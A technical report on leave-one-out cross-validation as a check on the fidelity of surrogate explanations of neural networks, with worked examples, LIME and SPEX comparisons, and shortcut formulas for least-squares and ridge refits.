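# Leave-one-out cross-validation as a check on surrogate explanations of neural networks

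## Surrogate explanations and the leave-one-out error

A surrogate explanation of a neural network is a simpler model, such as a straight line, a short polynomial or a small decision tree, that a person can read and that gives roughly the same outputs as the network. Building one means choosing some inputs, running the network on each, and fitting the simpler model to the outputs. This treats the network as a black box because it ignores the weights. Below, *f* is the black box, *g* is the surrogate, and the measured points are the inputs used to fit *g*.

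Leave-one-out cross-validation checks a surrogate model *g* by leaving out each measured point in turn, refitting *g* to the rest, and comparing its output at the missing point with the black box's. Statisticians developed the method to judge predictions from noisy data, and it only partly applies to surrogates.

### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is meant to hold for all inputs of interest. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions instead of to the costs. The linear model reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's outputs. *When stakes are high* (2020) applies the same idea to another kind of black box, gradient boosting machines, which add up many small decision trees, and compares three kinds of surrogate on six datasets. A generalised linear model did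 best on five and captured 90% of the black box's output variance on average.

A local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one input. The best-known way of building one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed for explaining single predictions. LIME starts by describing the input *x* as a list of parts that a person can recognise: the words of a text, say, or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many altered copies of *x* by switching off random subsets of those parts, and queries the black box on every copy. Copies that resemble *x* get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. Finally LIME fits a linear model with at most *K* non-zero coefficients, choosing the *K* parts with the lasso (a regression method that drops weak predictors) and setting their coefficients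 by least squares. The quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *z* is an altered copy, *z′* its list of parts switched on or off, *D* a measure of distance, and σ the width that decides how far "near *x*" reaches.

The *K* coefficients are the explanation. In one demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a text classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The local surrogate for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

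### What a surrogate can be right about

A surrogate can match *f*'s outputs, match the real-world data that *f* is meant to predict, or work the way *f* works inside. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others, though people often conflate them.

In the insurance example, the surrogate matched the network closely but was less accurate at predicting the actual costs. On those costs, the network had an R² (the share of variance accounted for) of 0.87, a linear model fitted directly to the costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67. The directly fitted model would therefore have been a better choice for a simple account of insurance costs. The surrogate's lower R² is not a flaw in it as an explanation of the network, since an explanation should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

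From here on, fidelity means agreement between the outputs of *g* and the outputs of *f* over a stated set of inputs. It is a standard criterion for explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 362 publications on evaluating explanations into 41 groups of metrics, lists it among seven qualities that such metrics address. The set of inputs is essential to the definition because fidelity can change with it. When Eshbaugh repeated the exercise on California house prices, training on the middle 80% of the income range, a linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 within that range and 0.29 in the lowest tenth of incomes. For local surrogates, the set usually consists of artificial inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for instance, measures local fidelity as the R² between surrogate and black box on data generated around the input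 in question, so the result depends on how the data are generated.

Faithfulness is the wider claim that an explanation reflects how the black box works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes it as accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process". The paper also states the assumption that lets people infer faithfulness from fidelity: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a surrogate is faithful if its outputs always match the network's and unfaithful if they differ. This assumption is strong, since two models can compute the same outputs in different ways. Fidelity is therefore one kind of evidence for faithfulness, and it is more useful for refuting the claim than for establishing it.

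Papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses "fidelity" to mean agreement with the model's underlying mechanisms, which is faithfulness in the sense above. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness as reflecting the model's internal computation but measure it by the loss between a surrogate's outputs and the model's. To interpret a score for either one, a reader needs to know which outputs were used and at which inputs. The leave-one-out error measures fidelity, and it uses neither real-world outcomes nor information about the network's internals.

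### Why agreement at the fitted points is weak evidence

Comparing *g* with *f* at the measured points can overstate fidelity, because fitting sets the coefficients of *g* to make the disagreement at those points small. It is still the obvious measure, since the outputs of *f* are already available. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful the explanation is on the same altered copies that produced it, and showing the user the result. This may be harmless enough with 5,000 copies and ten coefficients, but it would be close to worthless with only twenty copies.

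A surrogate with as many free coefficients as measured points can match every point, whatever *f* does. A polynomial of degree *n* − 1 passes through any *n* points with different inputs. A decision tree of unlimited depth does the same by giving each point its own leaf. When *LIMEtree* (2020) used trees without a depth limit to explain the outputs of a pretrained image classifier, the trees reached perfect fidelity, which the paper treats as expected.

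The usual summary of agreement at the fitted points is the in-sample R². Write $\bar f$ for the mean of the black box's outputs at the *n* measured points and *V* for their variance:

$$R^2_{\text{in-sample}}=1-\frac{1}{V}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr)^2,\qquad V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-\bar f\,\bigr)^2$$

The leave-one-out error changes one thing. In place of $g(x_i)$ it puts $g_{-i}(x_i)$, the output at $x_i$ of a surrogate that the same fitting procedure produces from the other *n* − 1 points:

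$$E_{\text{LOO}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-g_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

The leave-one-out score is $1-E_{\text{LOO}}/V$, where $E_{\text{LOO}}$ is the leave-one-out error and $V$ is the variance of the outputs. A score of 1 means that the refits predict every left-out output exactly. A score of 0 means that they do no better than the mean of the outputs, and a negative score, which has no lower limit, means that they do worse. Computing the score directly takes *n* refits, but for least-squares surrogates a shortcut formula gives the results of all *n* from a single fit.

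A network with two hidden ReLU units shows the difference. These units pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, and two of them can compute *f*(*x*) = |*x*|. Suppose someone queries this network at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, gets 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and fits polynomials of increasing degree by least squares.

| Surrogate | Coefficients | In-sample R² | Leave-one-out error | Leave-one-out score |
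|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.00 | 2.08 | −2.72 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.92 | 6.89 | −11.30 |
| Quartic | 5 | 1.00 | no unique refit | none |

The quartic has a perfect in-sample R² but is wrong nearly everywhere outside the sample. At *x* = 0.5 it gives 0.28 where the network gives 0.5, and at *x* = 3 it gives −3 where the network gives 3. Its leave-one-out error is undefined, because infinitely many quartics pass through the four points that remain when one is removed.

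The quadratic and cubic fits are the same curve, because the points are symmetric about zero and the least-squares cubic therefore has a cubic coefficient of zero. Yet the quadratic scores 0.57 and the cubic −11.30. Without the point at *x* = 2, the cubic has four coefficients for four points, so it passes through all of them and predicts 6 where the network gives 2. The quadratic without that point predicts 2.5. With points this few and this far apart, the leave-one-out error therefore evaluates the fitting procedure, and the particular curve only indirectly. Stone (1974) noted in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* that the criterion strictly concerns samples of size *n* − 1, and thought the gain in realism perhaps justified this slight conservatism. The effect is nearly always small with thousands of points, but it plainly matters with five.

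Leave-one-out cross-validation is sometimes confused with a method for attributing a prediction to its input features, which is also called "leave one out". That method deletes one feature from an input, such as a word from a sentence, and records how much the network's output changes. It belongs to the family of tests that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss as erasure. It involves no refitting and doesn't require a surrogate. Leave-one-out cross-validation keeps every feature and drops a whole measured point, together with the black box's output there.

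### Where the check comes from

*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces the concern behind cross-validation to Larson, who in 1931 split data in two to see how much worse a regression equation did on cases that weren't used to fit it. Mosteller and Tukey gave an early and clear description of the leave-one-out version in 1968, remarking that it "squeezes the data almost dry". *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) cites work by Stone, Allen and Geisser in the 1970s for the procedure in its modern form. Stone preferred the word "assessment" because "validation" had "a ring of excessive confidence about it". Allen's variant, called PRESS (predicted residual sum of squares), adds up the squared errors instead of averaging them, and Golub, Heath and Wahba treat it as the same thing as ordinary cross-validation.

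These statisticians had noisy measurements in mind. Lei attributes the gap between error on fitted data and error on new data to noise, which influences the fit and then makes it look more accurate than it is when the same data are used to test it. A trained network with fixed weights and no randomness at query time always gives the same output for the same input, so the gap can come only from the surrogate's flexibility in fitting the measured points. The two settings also differ in how the data are chosen. According to the 2009 survey, a left-out observation can stand in for new data if all the observations are independent draws from one distribution. A surrogate's measured points are often a grid or another set that someone designed, in which case a left-out point is not guaranteed to represent new data.

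Engineers applied the method to a problem much closer to explaining a network. Their simulation programs took hours or days to run, so they replaced them with fast approximations, called surrogates or metamodels. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) recommended checking these with leave-one-out predictions, because the check needs no simulation runs beyond those used for the fit. *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes* (2010) gives the same reason for the popularity of cross-validation in the field.

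The surrogate that Jones and colleagues used needed a check of this kind because it passes exactly through every point it was fitted to, so its in-sample R² is always 1, however poorly it predicts other points. They fitted it to 21 values of a standard test function, the Goldstein–Price function, plotted the true values against the leave-one-out predictions, and found a very weak relationship. Refitting to the logarithm of the function improved the predictions, though they still called the accuracy "not great".

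Engineers still routinely use the leave-one-out error, often alongside other measures. Minini and Wasem (2025), in *A sampling method based on highest density regions*, compared ways of placing the measured points on nine problems, using the leave-one-out error as one of four measures. The leave-one-out score is meant to estimate what engineers call the predictivity coefficient, or Q². Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022), in *Model predictivity assessment*, define the ideal value of Q² with an integral of the squared error over the whole input space, weighted by how much accuracy matters in each part. The leave-one-out score replaces that integral with an average over the measured points.

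The leave-one-out error is computed only at measured points, but people usually assume the explanation holds beyond them. Of the four polynomials fitted to |*x*|, the quadratic had the best leave-one-out score, yet at *x* = 10 it gives 43.2, while the network gives 10.

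## Choosing the region, the measured points and the kind of test

The quadratic's large error at *x* = 10 is a fault only if someone claims the quadratic describes the network there. The region of claim is the set of inputs over which the surrogate is supposed to hold, along with the weight given to each input. It has to be chosen before the measured points and the test, because the points should represent it and the test should measure error over it.

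### The region of claim

For a global surrogate, the region is usually a distribution of data, such as the people who apply to one insurer, with common kinds of applicant weighted more heavily than rare ones. For a local surrogate, it is usually a ball around one input. For an explanation of a language model's response to a prompt, it is often a set of masked versions of that prompt, in which a placeholder replaces some of the words. A six-word prompt has 2⁶ = 64 such versions, including the one with nothing masked.

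The weight given to each masked version of a prompt affects which region is tested, and it is easy to overlook. If all masked versions of a 256-word film review count equally, the average version keeps 128 words, and almost all keep between 104 and 152. A surrogate can then score well by predicting the model's response to reviews with about half their words missing, so a good score is little evidence that it predicts the effect of deleting one word from the full review. LIME gives more weight to lightly masked versions, so its region is different even for the same prompt.

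### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

A simple surrogate fits a small region more easily than a large one. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe this as a trade-off between the surrogate's complexity, fidelity and coverage, meaning the size of the region. Wider coverage generally lowers fidelity or requires a more complex surrogate. They prefer wide coverage when it doesn't sacrifice too much fidelity or simplicity, since a surrogate that is accurate only in a tiny region is probably not much use.

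In one experiment, they trained a neural network to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. They chose one input, drew 2,000 points uniformly from a disc around it, and fitted a logistic regression (a linear classifier with one coefficient per feature) to the network's predictions. They repeated this with discs of other sizes. Accuracy generally fell as the radius grew, and the first feature's coefficient changed from negative in the smaller discs to positive in the largest. To see how much the random draw mattered, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a separate draw of 200 points. One coefficient still changed sign, on average, as the radius grew.

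The change of sign matters more to a reader than the loss of accuracy. The small-disc surrogate implies that raising the feature makes one class less likely, and the large-disc surrogate implies the opposite. Each can be right about its own region, so an explanation is incomplete without a stated radius. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend looking at a range of radii instead of fixing one in advance, and in their example the coefficients had almost settled by the two smallest discs. This is a sensible way to explore, but anyone who keeps shrinking the region until the score looks good may end up with an accurate surrogate that doesn't answer the reader's question. The purpose of the explanation should therefore limit how small the region can get.

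A perfect score can be trivial if the region is very small. For the network that computes |*x*|, the output is linear within a distance of 1 from *x* = 1. A line fitted there has a leave-one-out score of 1 but does not reveal the bend at zero. The documentation of eli5, a Python library for explaining models, includes a similar caution that a high score for LIME may mean only that the generated data are too easy, or that the kernel leaves too small an area to be interesting.

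### Where the measured points come from

Existing data, such as the network's own test set, are often close to independent draws from the data distribution, so left-out points can stand in for new data of the same kind. But they can't show how well the surrogate works on combinations of inputs that are missing from the data. For example, in a dataset where tall people are nearly always heavy, a linear surrogate could attribute the network's output to height, weight or many mixtures of the two with almost no effect on the leave-one-out error.

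Random perturbations supply the missing combinations, but the error then applies to a distribution that the analyst made up. For numerical features in a table, Ribeiro's Python package lime draws each feature separately from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. If the features included height and weight, it would therefore produce many tall, light people. By default, it also centres the samples on the average input instead of the input it is explaining, so most of them may be far from an unusual input. An option centres them on the explained input instead.

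A space-filling design spreads the points evenly over the region. One example is the Latin hypercube, which divides each feature's range into as many slices as there are points and puts one point in each slice. The lime package offers it as an alternative to ordinary random sampling. Designs like this are useful when only a few measurements are practical, because they avoid querying nearly the same input twice.

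The leave-one-out error is harder to interpret for such a design, because removing a point leaves a gap. Suppose the points lie on a line at a regular spacing *h*. A left-out interior point is then a distance *h* from its nearest remaining neighbour, whereas a random new input is on average only *h*/4 from the nearest measured point. If the network's output varies smoothly, the leave-one-out error will tend to be larger than the error between the points.

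### The distance kernel and the effective number of points

For a local surrogate, the distance kernel sets the region. With LIME's formula, a point at distance σ from the input gets 37% of the full weight, and a point at 2σ gets 2%. Changing σ therefore changes which part of the network's behaviour the surrogate describes.

It also changes how much evidence there is. Thousands of points contribute little if nearly all of them have weights close to zero. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of points:

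$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of point *i*. If *m* points have equal weight and the rest have none, the result is *m*. If one point outweighs all the others together many times over, the result is close to 1.

Suppose someone wants to explain the |*x*| network at *x* = 1, where its true slope is 1. They fit a weighted straight line to the same five measured points as before.

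| Width σ | Weights at −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Effective number of points | Slope of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 1.00, 0.02 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.37, 1.00, 0.37 | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.37, 0.64, 0.89, 1.00, 0.89 | 4.6 | 0.15 |

The widest kernel uses nearly all the points, but its slope is mostly an average over the two arms of the V. The narrowest kernel gets the slope right with little more than one effective point, because the network's outputs have no noise and the three nearest points happen to lie on one line. A leave-one-out error with the same weights would consist almost entirely of the error at *x* = 1, so it would provide very little evidence about the neighbourhood.

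Distances grow with the number of features, so the effective number of points can fall sharply. For example, in a table with ten features, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a width of 1 reduces 5,000 normally distributed samples around the average input to about 260 effective points. According to the documentation of an explanation toolkit from deel-ai, users should adjust the width to the size of their inputs, because otherwise all the weights end up close to zero.

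Default widths grow with the number of features, but they differ between programs. The default in lime is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, while the R version uses the square root itself, according to *LIME and Neighborhood*. For ten features, lime's rule gives a width of 2.4, which leaves about 3,500 effective points out of 5,000 in the example above. A kernel that discounts the samples so little is hardly local. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) makes the same criticism of LIME's default.

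If the samples are drawn from the kernel's own distribution, more of them fall near the input and all of them count equally, so the effective number of samples equals the actual number. Shrestha and colleagues do this by picking a random direction from the input and then a random distance, with probabilities that follow the kernel.

### Fresh test points, leave-one-out or k-fold

Anyone with access to a network can usually query it again. The most direct test is then to draw new inputs from the region of claim, run the network on them and compare its outputs with the surrogate's. This provides more evidence than leave-one-out, and it tests the surrogate that people will read rather than refits that nobody will use. The quadratic and cubic fits to |*x*| are the same curve but had very different leave-one-out scores. On new inputs spread evenly from −2 to 2, both have an R² of 0.91.

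Measuring fresh points for testing often takes little time. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied which attention heads (components that move information between words) matter when the language model Llama 3.1 8B answers history questions. They switched off random sets of heads and measured the model's accuracy. Each measurement took about 1.7 seconds, so 5,000 of them took about two and a half hours. At that rate, another thousand for testing would take less than half an hour.

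Leave-one-out is worth using when each measurement takes a lot of time, labor or computation. One measurement might be an agent working on a task for several hours, a panel of people rating an output, or a network trained from scratch. Suppose someone varies four settings of an agent's task, has time for 30 runs, and wants a quadratic surrogate with all the pairwise products, which has 15 coefficients. Reserving ten runs for testing leaves 20 to determine the 15 coefficients. Leave-one-out uses 29 runs in each refit, and the final surrogate uses all 30.

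Leave-one-out cross-validation can also help when the data are fixed, for example when a developer has withdrawn the model and only logs remain. Fixed data alone don't justify using it, though, if there are enough to set some aside for testing. In another experiment, Butler and colleagues explained how 50,000 training images affected an image classifier's predictions, using 300,000 existing training runs, each on a random half of the images. Repeating those runs would be very expensive, but several thousand of them could be set aside for testing with almost no harm to the fit.

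*K*-fold cross-validation splits the measured points into *k* groups, often five or ten, and refits the surrogate without each group in turn. Leave-one-out is the special case in which every group contains one point. Five-fold validation needs only five refits, but each uses just 80% of the points. Stone's observation that leave-one-out concerns samples of size *n* − 1 therefore applies more strongly to five-fold validation. With 30 runs, each refit would have 24 points for the surrogate's 15 coefficients. The result also depends on the random split into groups, which leave-one-out doesn't need.

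For least-squares surrogates with few points, leave-one-out is usually better than five-fold validation, since the shortcut formula removes the extra computation. It can be impractical for other surrogates. Butler and colleagues fit gradient boosted trees, which have no such shortcut, and choose among 18 combinations of settings. For a 256-word review at their smallest budget of 4,096 masks, five-fold validation takes 90 fits, while leave-one-out would take 73,728.

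### How published methods score their surrogates

The R² that lime reports is in-sample. The function that fits the surrogate returns what the documentation calls "the R^2 value of the returned explanation", computed on the same perturbed inputs used for the fit. This matters little with the default settings for tables. The defaults for images are riskier because they draw 1,000 samples and in practice allow a coefficient for every patch of the image. An image with 200 patches has only five samples per coefficient, and effectively fewer once the samples are weighted. Computing an out-of-sample R² on a second set of perturbed images would require another 1,000 queries to the network.

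Shrestha and colleagues used fresh points to compare LIME, LEMON and their own HF-LIME on five tabular datasets and three kinds of black box, including a neural network with three hidden layers. LEMON keeps a linear surrogate but draws its samples directly from the kernel's distribution around the input. HF-LIME samples in the same way but fits a piecewise linear function. To test each explanation, they drew 50,000 new samples from the kernel's distribution and computed the root mean squared error between the black box's probabilities and the surrogate's. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. The choice of measured points therefore made a large difference even when the surrogate stayed linear.

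For the neural network on a wine dataset, LIME's error was 0.06 at a kernel width of 0.1, 0.50 at the default width and 0.81 at a width of 4. A surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5, because the network's outputs are probabilities. The larger errors probably arose partly because LIME was fitted and tested on different regions. LIME takes its samples from the range of the data and then weights them, but with a wide kernel many of the test samples fall well outside that range. LEMON and HF-LIME were fitted to samples from the same distribution as the test. The comparison is fair for a claim about the whole kernel region, but it makes LIME look worse than it should if the claim covers only realistic wines.

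For language models, *SPEX* (Spectral Explainer; Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for sets of words to the surrogate. A surrogate that gives each word only its own separate effect can't represent how "never" and "fails" work as a pair in "Her acting never fails to impress". Each SPEX term adds or subtracts a fixed amount, depending on whether an even or odd number of words in its set remain unmasked. A prompt of *n* words has 2ⁿ possible terms, but SPEX assumes that only a few of them are large. It uses masking patterns from error-correcting codes to find the large terms without trying them all. This still takes 16,128 queries for inputs of 8 to 11 words and 43,008 for inputs of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 words.

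Kang and colleagues scored each surrogate by its R² on 10,000 random masks per input, with all masks equally likely. These are their average scores for a small language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews.

| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks because most of the test masks had probably already been used for fitting. A review of 11 words has only 2,048 masked versions, far fewer than the number of queries used for fitting. Longer reviews avoid this problem because a random mask is almost certain to be new. The missing interactions explain the gap better than the fact that LIME favours lightly masked reviews and the test does not. A linear surrogate fitted with all masks equally likely scored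 almost the same as LIME on the reviews.

ProxySPEX, the later method from the same group, uses fewer queries. Butler and colleagues observed that when a set of words has a large joint effect, smaller sets within it usually have large effects too. Boosted trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's responses to random masks. It then converts the trees into the same kind of terms as SPEX and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in their tests on film reviews and image captions. The method uses 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* masks, where *n* is the number of words or other parts in the input.

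On 1,000 test masks per input, ProxySPEX outperformed a linear surrogate fitted with the lasso by roughly 15 to 25% on average across four datasets. For the reviews and captions, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. The linear surrogate stopped improving as the number of masks grew, because more measurements cannot add the terms it lacks. ProxySPEX has a similar limit. Its boosted trees did poorly in simulations where large joint effects appeared without smaller ones inside them. Butler and colleagues used cross-validation only to choose settings and to decide whether to re-estimate the terms by regression. They calculated their reported scores on the separate test masks.

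## Computing the leave-one-out error

Without separate test points, the evidence has to come from the measured points alone. The plain algorithm for the leave-one-out error is a loop:

1. Set aside one measured point $x_i$ and the black box's output there.
2. Run the whole fitting procedure on the other *n* − 1 points to get a surrogate $g_{-i}$.
3. Record the held-out residual, $r_i=f(x_i)-g_{-i}(x_i)$.
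4. Put the point back and repeat for the next one.
5. Average the squares of the *n* held-out residuals.

With 30 points and a short polynomial, the *n* refits take a fraction of a second. The loop works for every kind of surrogate, so it is the safest choice when it is fast enough. The surrogate to report is still the one fitted to all the data, as *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* advises for medical classifiers.

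### The shortcut for least squares

For a least-squares surrogate, one fit to all *n* points gives every held-out residual. The calculation needs two numbers for each point. One is the ordinary residual, $e_i=f(x_i)-g(x_i)$. The other is the leverage $h_i$, which measures how strongly the output at a point pulls the fitted value there. If the output at $x_i$ rose by 1 and the others stayed the same, the fitted value at $x_i$ would rise by $h_i$. Let *X* be a table with a row $x_i^\top$ for each measured point and a column for each coefficient, including a column of ones for the intercept. Then

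$$h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i,\qquad r_i=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}$$

To see why the second formula holds, suppose we replace the output at $x_i$ with the refit's prediction, $g_{-i}(x_i)$, and fit the surrogate to all *n* points. The result is $g_{-i}$ again, because it already has the smallest possible squared error on the other points and its error at the altered point is zero.

The replacement lowers the output at $x_i$ by $r_i$. By the definition of leverage, it therefore lowers the fitted value there by $h_i r_i$:

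$$g_{-i}(x_i)=g(x_i)-h_i r_i$$

Subtracting both sides from $f(x_i)$ gives $r_i=e_i+h_i r_i$, and solving for $r_i$ gives the shortcut.

*Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training* (2022) credits the formula to Allen's work of 1974. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, connects it with the Sherman–Morrison identity, a rule for updating a matrix inverse after removing one row, and notes that the formula is exact for any arrangement of the points. The argument doesn't depend on assumptions about noise, so it also holds for the outputs of a trained network, but it requires the columns of *X* to be the same in every refit.

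The leverages of a least-squares fit add up to the number of coefficients, so their average is that number divided by *n*. A few extreme inputs can account for a large share of the total. In one of Tipton's comparisons, with 100 observations and ten predictors, skewed predictors raised the largest leverage from 0.11 to 0.68. The shortcut multiplies a residual by 1.1 at a leverage of 0.11 and by 3.1 at 0.68.

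### A worked example

A single ReLU unit computes *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*). Its outputs at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the least-squares line through them is 0.6 + 0.5*x*. For a straight line, the leverage of the point at $x_i$ is 1/*n* plus the squared distance of $x_i$ from the average input, divided by the sum of those squared distances over all points. In this example, the leverage is $0.2 + x_i^2/10$.

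| *x* | Network | Line | Residual | Leverage | Held-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.00 |

The squared residuals add up to 0.70, and the squared deviations of the outputs from their mean of 0.6 add up to 3.20. The in-sample R² is therefore 1 − 0.70/3.20 = 0.78. The squared held-out residuals add up to 2.60. Their mean, the leave-one-out error, is 0.52, and the leave-one-out score is 1 − 2.60/3.20 = 0.19. The two end points account for 2.00 of the 2.60, although the largest in-sample residual is at the middle point.

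Refitting the line without *x* = 2 confirms the last row. The remaining inputs average −0.5 and their outputs average 0.25. The least-squares slope is 1.5/5 = 0.3 and the intercept is 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.4. At *x* = 2, the refitted line gives 0.4 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0 and the network gives 2, so the held-out residual is 1.0.

When a program centres the inputs and handles the intercept separately, the leverage $h_i$ it computes leaves out the intercept's share, 1/*n*. *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) therefore divides by 1 − $h_i$ − 1/*n*. The 1/*n* is easy to forget, and omitting it in this example gives a score of 0.60 instead of 0.19.

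Some software reports generalised cross-validation (GCV), which replaces every leverage with the average. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the function lm.ridge in the R package MASS does this. With the average leverage of 0.4 at all five points, the score would be 0.39. GCV underestimates the leave-one-out error here because the end points have above-average leverage and sizeable residuals.

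### The choice of denominator

Authors divide the leave-one-out error by different measures of spread. *Development and Realization of Validation Benchmarks* (Mohammadi, 2021) uses the sum of squared deviations from the mean of all the outputs, as does the leave-one-out score in this report. *Surrogate modeling based on resampled polynomial chaos expansions* (Liu, Lesselier and colleagues, 2019) defines R² on test data with the sample variance, which divides the same sum by one less than the number of points. A third option is to recompute the mean with each point left out in turn, as when refitting the surrogate.

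The table shows all three applied to the example, where the leave-one-out error is 0.52 throughout. The last column gives the results for a surrogate that ignores *x* and always predicts the mean of the outputs it was fitted to.

| Measure of spread | Value | Score of the line | Score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations from the full mean, divided by *n* | 0.64 | 0.19 | −0.56 |
| Deviations from the full mean, divided by *n* − 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
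| Deviations from the mean without each point, divided by *n* | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

With the first measure, a score of zero means the surrogate predicts as accurately as the mean of all the outputs, including the one left out. A constant surrogate scores below zero because it is refitted without the left-out output. The third measure is a fairer test of whether the line predicts better than a constant under the same conditions. To convert a score *s* from the first measure to the third, calculate 1 − (1 − *s*)(*n* − 1)²/*n*². With 30 points, a score of 0.19 becomes 0.24, and with thousands of points the difference is negligible. Anyone comparing scores from small samples should check that they were calculated with the same denominator.

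### Weighted and penalised local surrogates

LIME's software fits its weighted surrogate by ridge regression by default. Ridge adds a penalty to the squared error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. The shortcut still works if the leverage comes from the matrix

$$H=X(X^\top WX+\lambda P)^{-1}X^\top W,\qquad h_i=H_{ii}$$

where *W* has the weights on its diagonal and *P* is an identity matrix with a zero in the intercept's place, so that the penalty leaves the intercept alone. The derivation needs only one change. The refit $g_{-i}$ now minimises the weighted error plus the penalty, and adding a point where its error is zero still changes nothing. *Scalable Bayesian regression in high dimensions with multiple data sources* (2017) derives the same formula for a general penalty matrix.

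For a local surrogate, the error and the variance should use the same weights as the fit:

$$E_{\text{LOO},w}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i^2}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad V_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i\bigl(f(x_i)-\bar f_w\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\bar f_w$ is the weighted mean of the outputs.

The shortcut is exact if the weights and λ are the same in every refit. Software can break this condition without the user noticing, because some programs rescale the weights to add up to 1 and some multiply the penalty by the number of points. Both change the balance between error and penalty when a point is removed, so refitting the model for each point will give slightly different results from the shortcut. Without a penalty, rescaling all the weights doesn't change the fit.

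Suppose we explain the ReLU network at *x* = 1, where its true slope is 1. The kernel has width 1, so the weights are the same as in the earlier |*x*| example. Weighted least squares gives a slope of 0.95, a weighted in-sample R² of 0.98 and a leave-one-out score of 0.96. A ridge penalty of λ = 1 reduces the slope to 0.43, the in-sample R² to 0.68 and the leave-one-out score to 0.07.

LIME's default penalty is also 1. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that this penalty can dominate the fit when the kernel is narrow, because the weighted errors are then tiny. It also argues that outputs without noise don't need a penalty. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) finds almost no difference between ridge and ordinary least squares at the default 5,000 samples and reasonable kernel widths. The two findings are compatible because the penalty matters only when it is large compared with the total weight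 of the samples.

### Gaussian processes

The surrogate that Jones, Schonlau and Welch used for engineering simulations was a Gaussian process. It predicts the output at *x* by adding up contributions from the measured points, and a kernel function *k* makes nearby points count more:

$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j\,k(x,x_j),\qquad \alpha=K^{-1}y$$

where *K* is the matrix of kernel values between measured points and *y* is the list of outputs. This surrogate passes through every measured point, so every residual is 0, every leverage is 1, and the least-squares shortcut becomes 0/0. A different formula gives the held-out residuals:

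$$r_i=\frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

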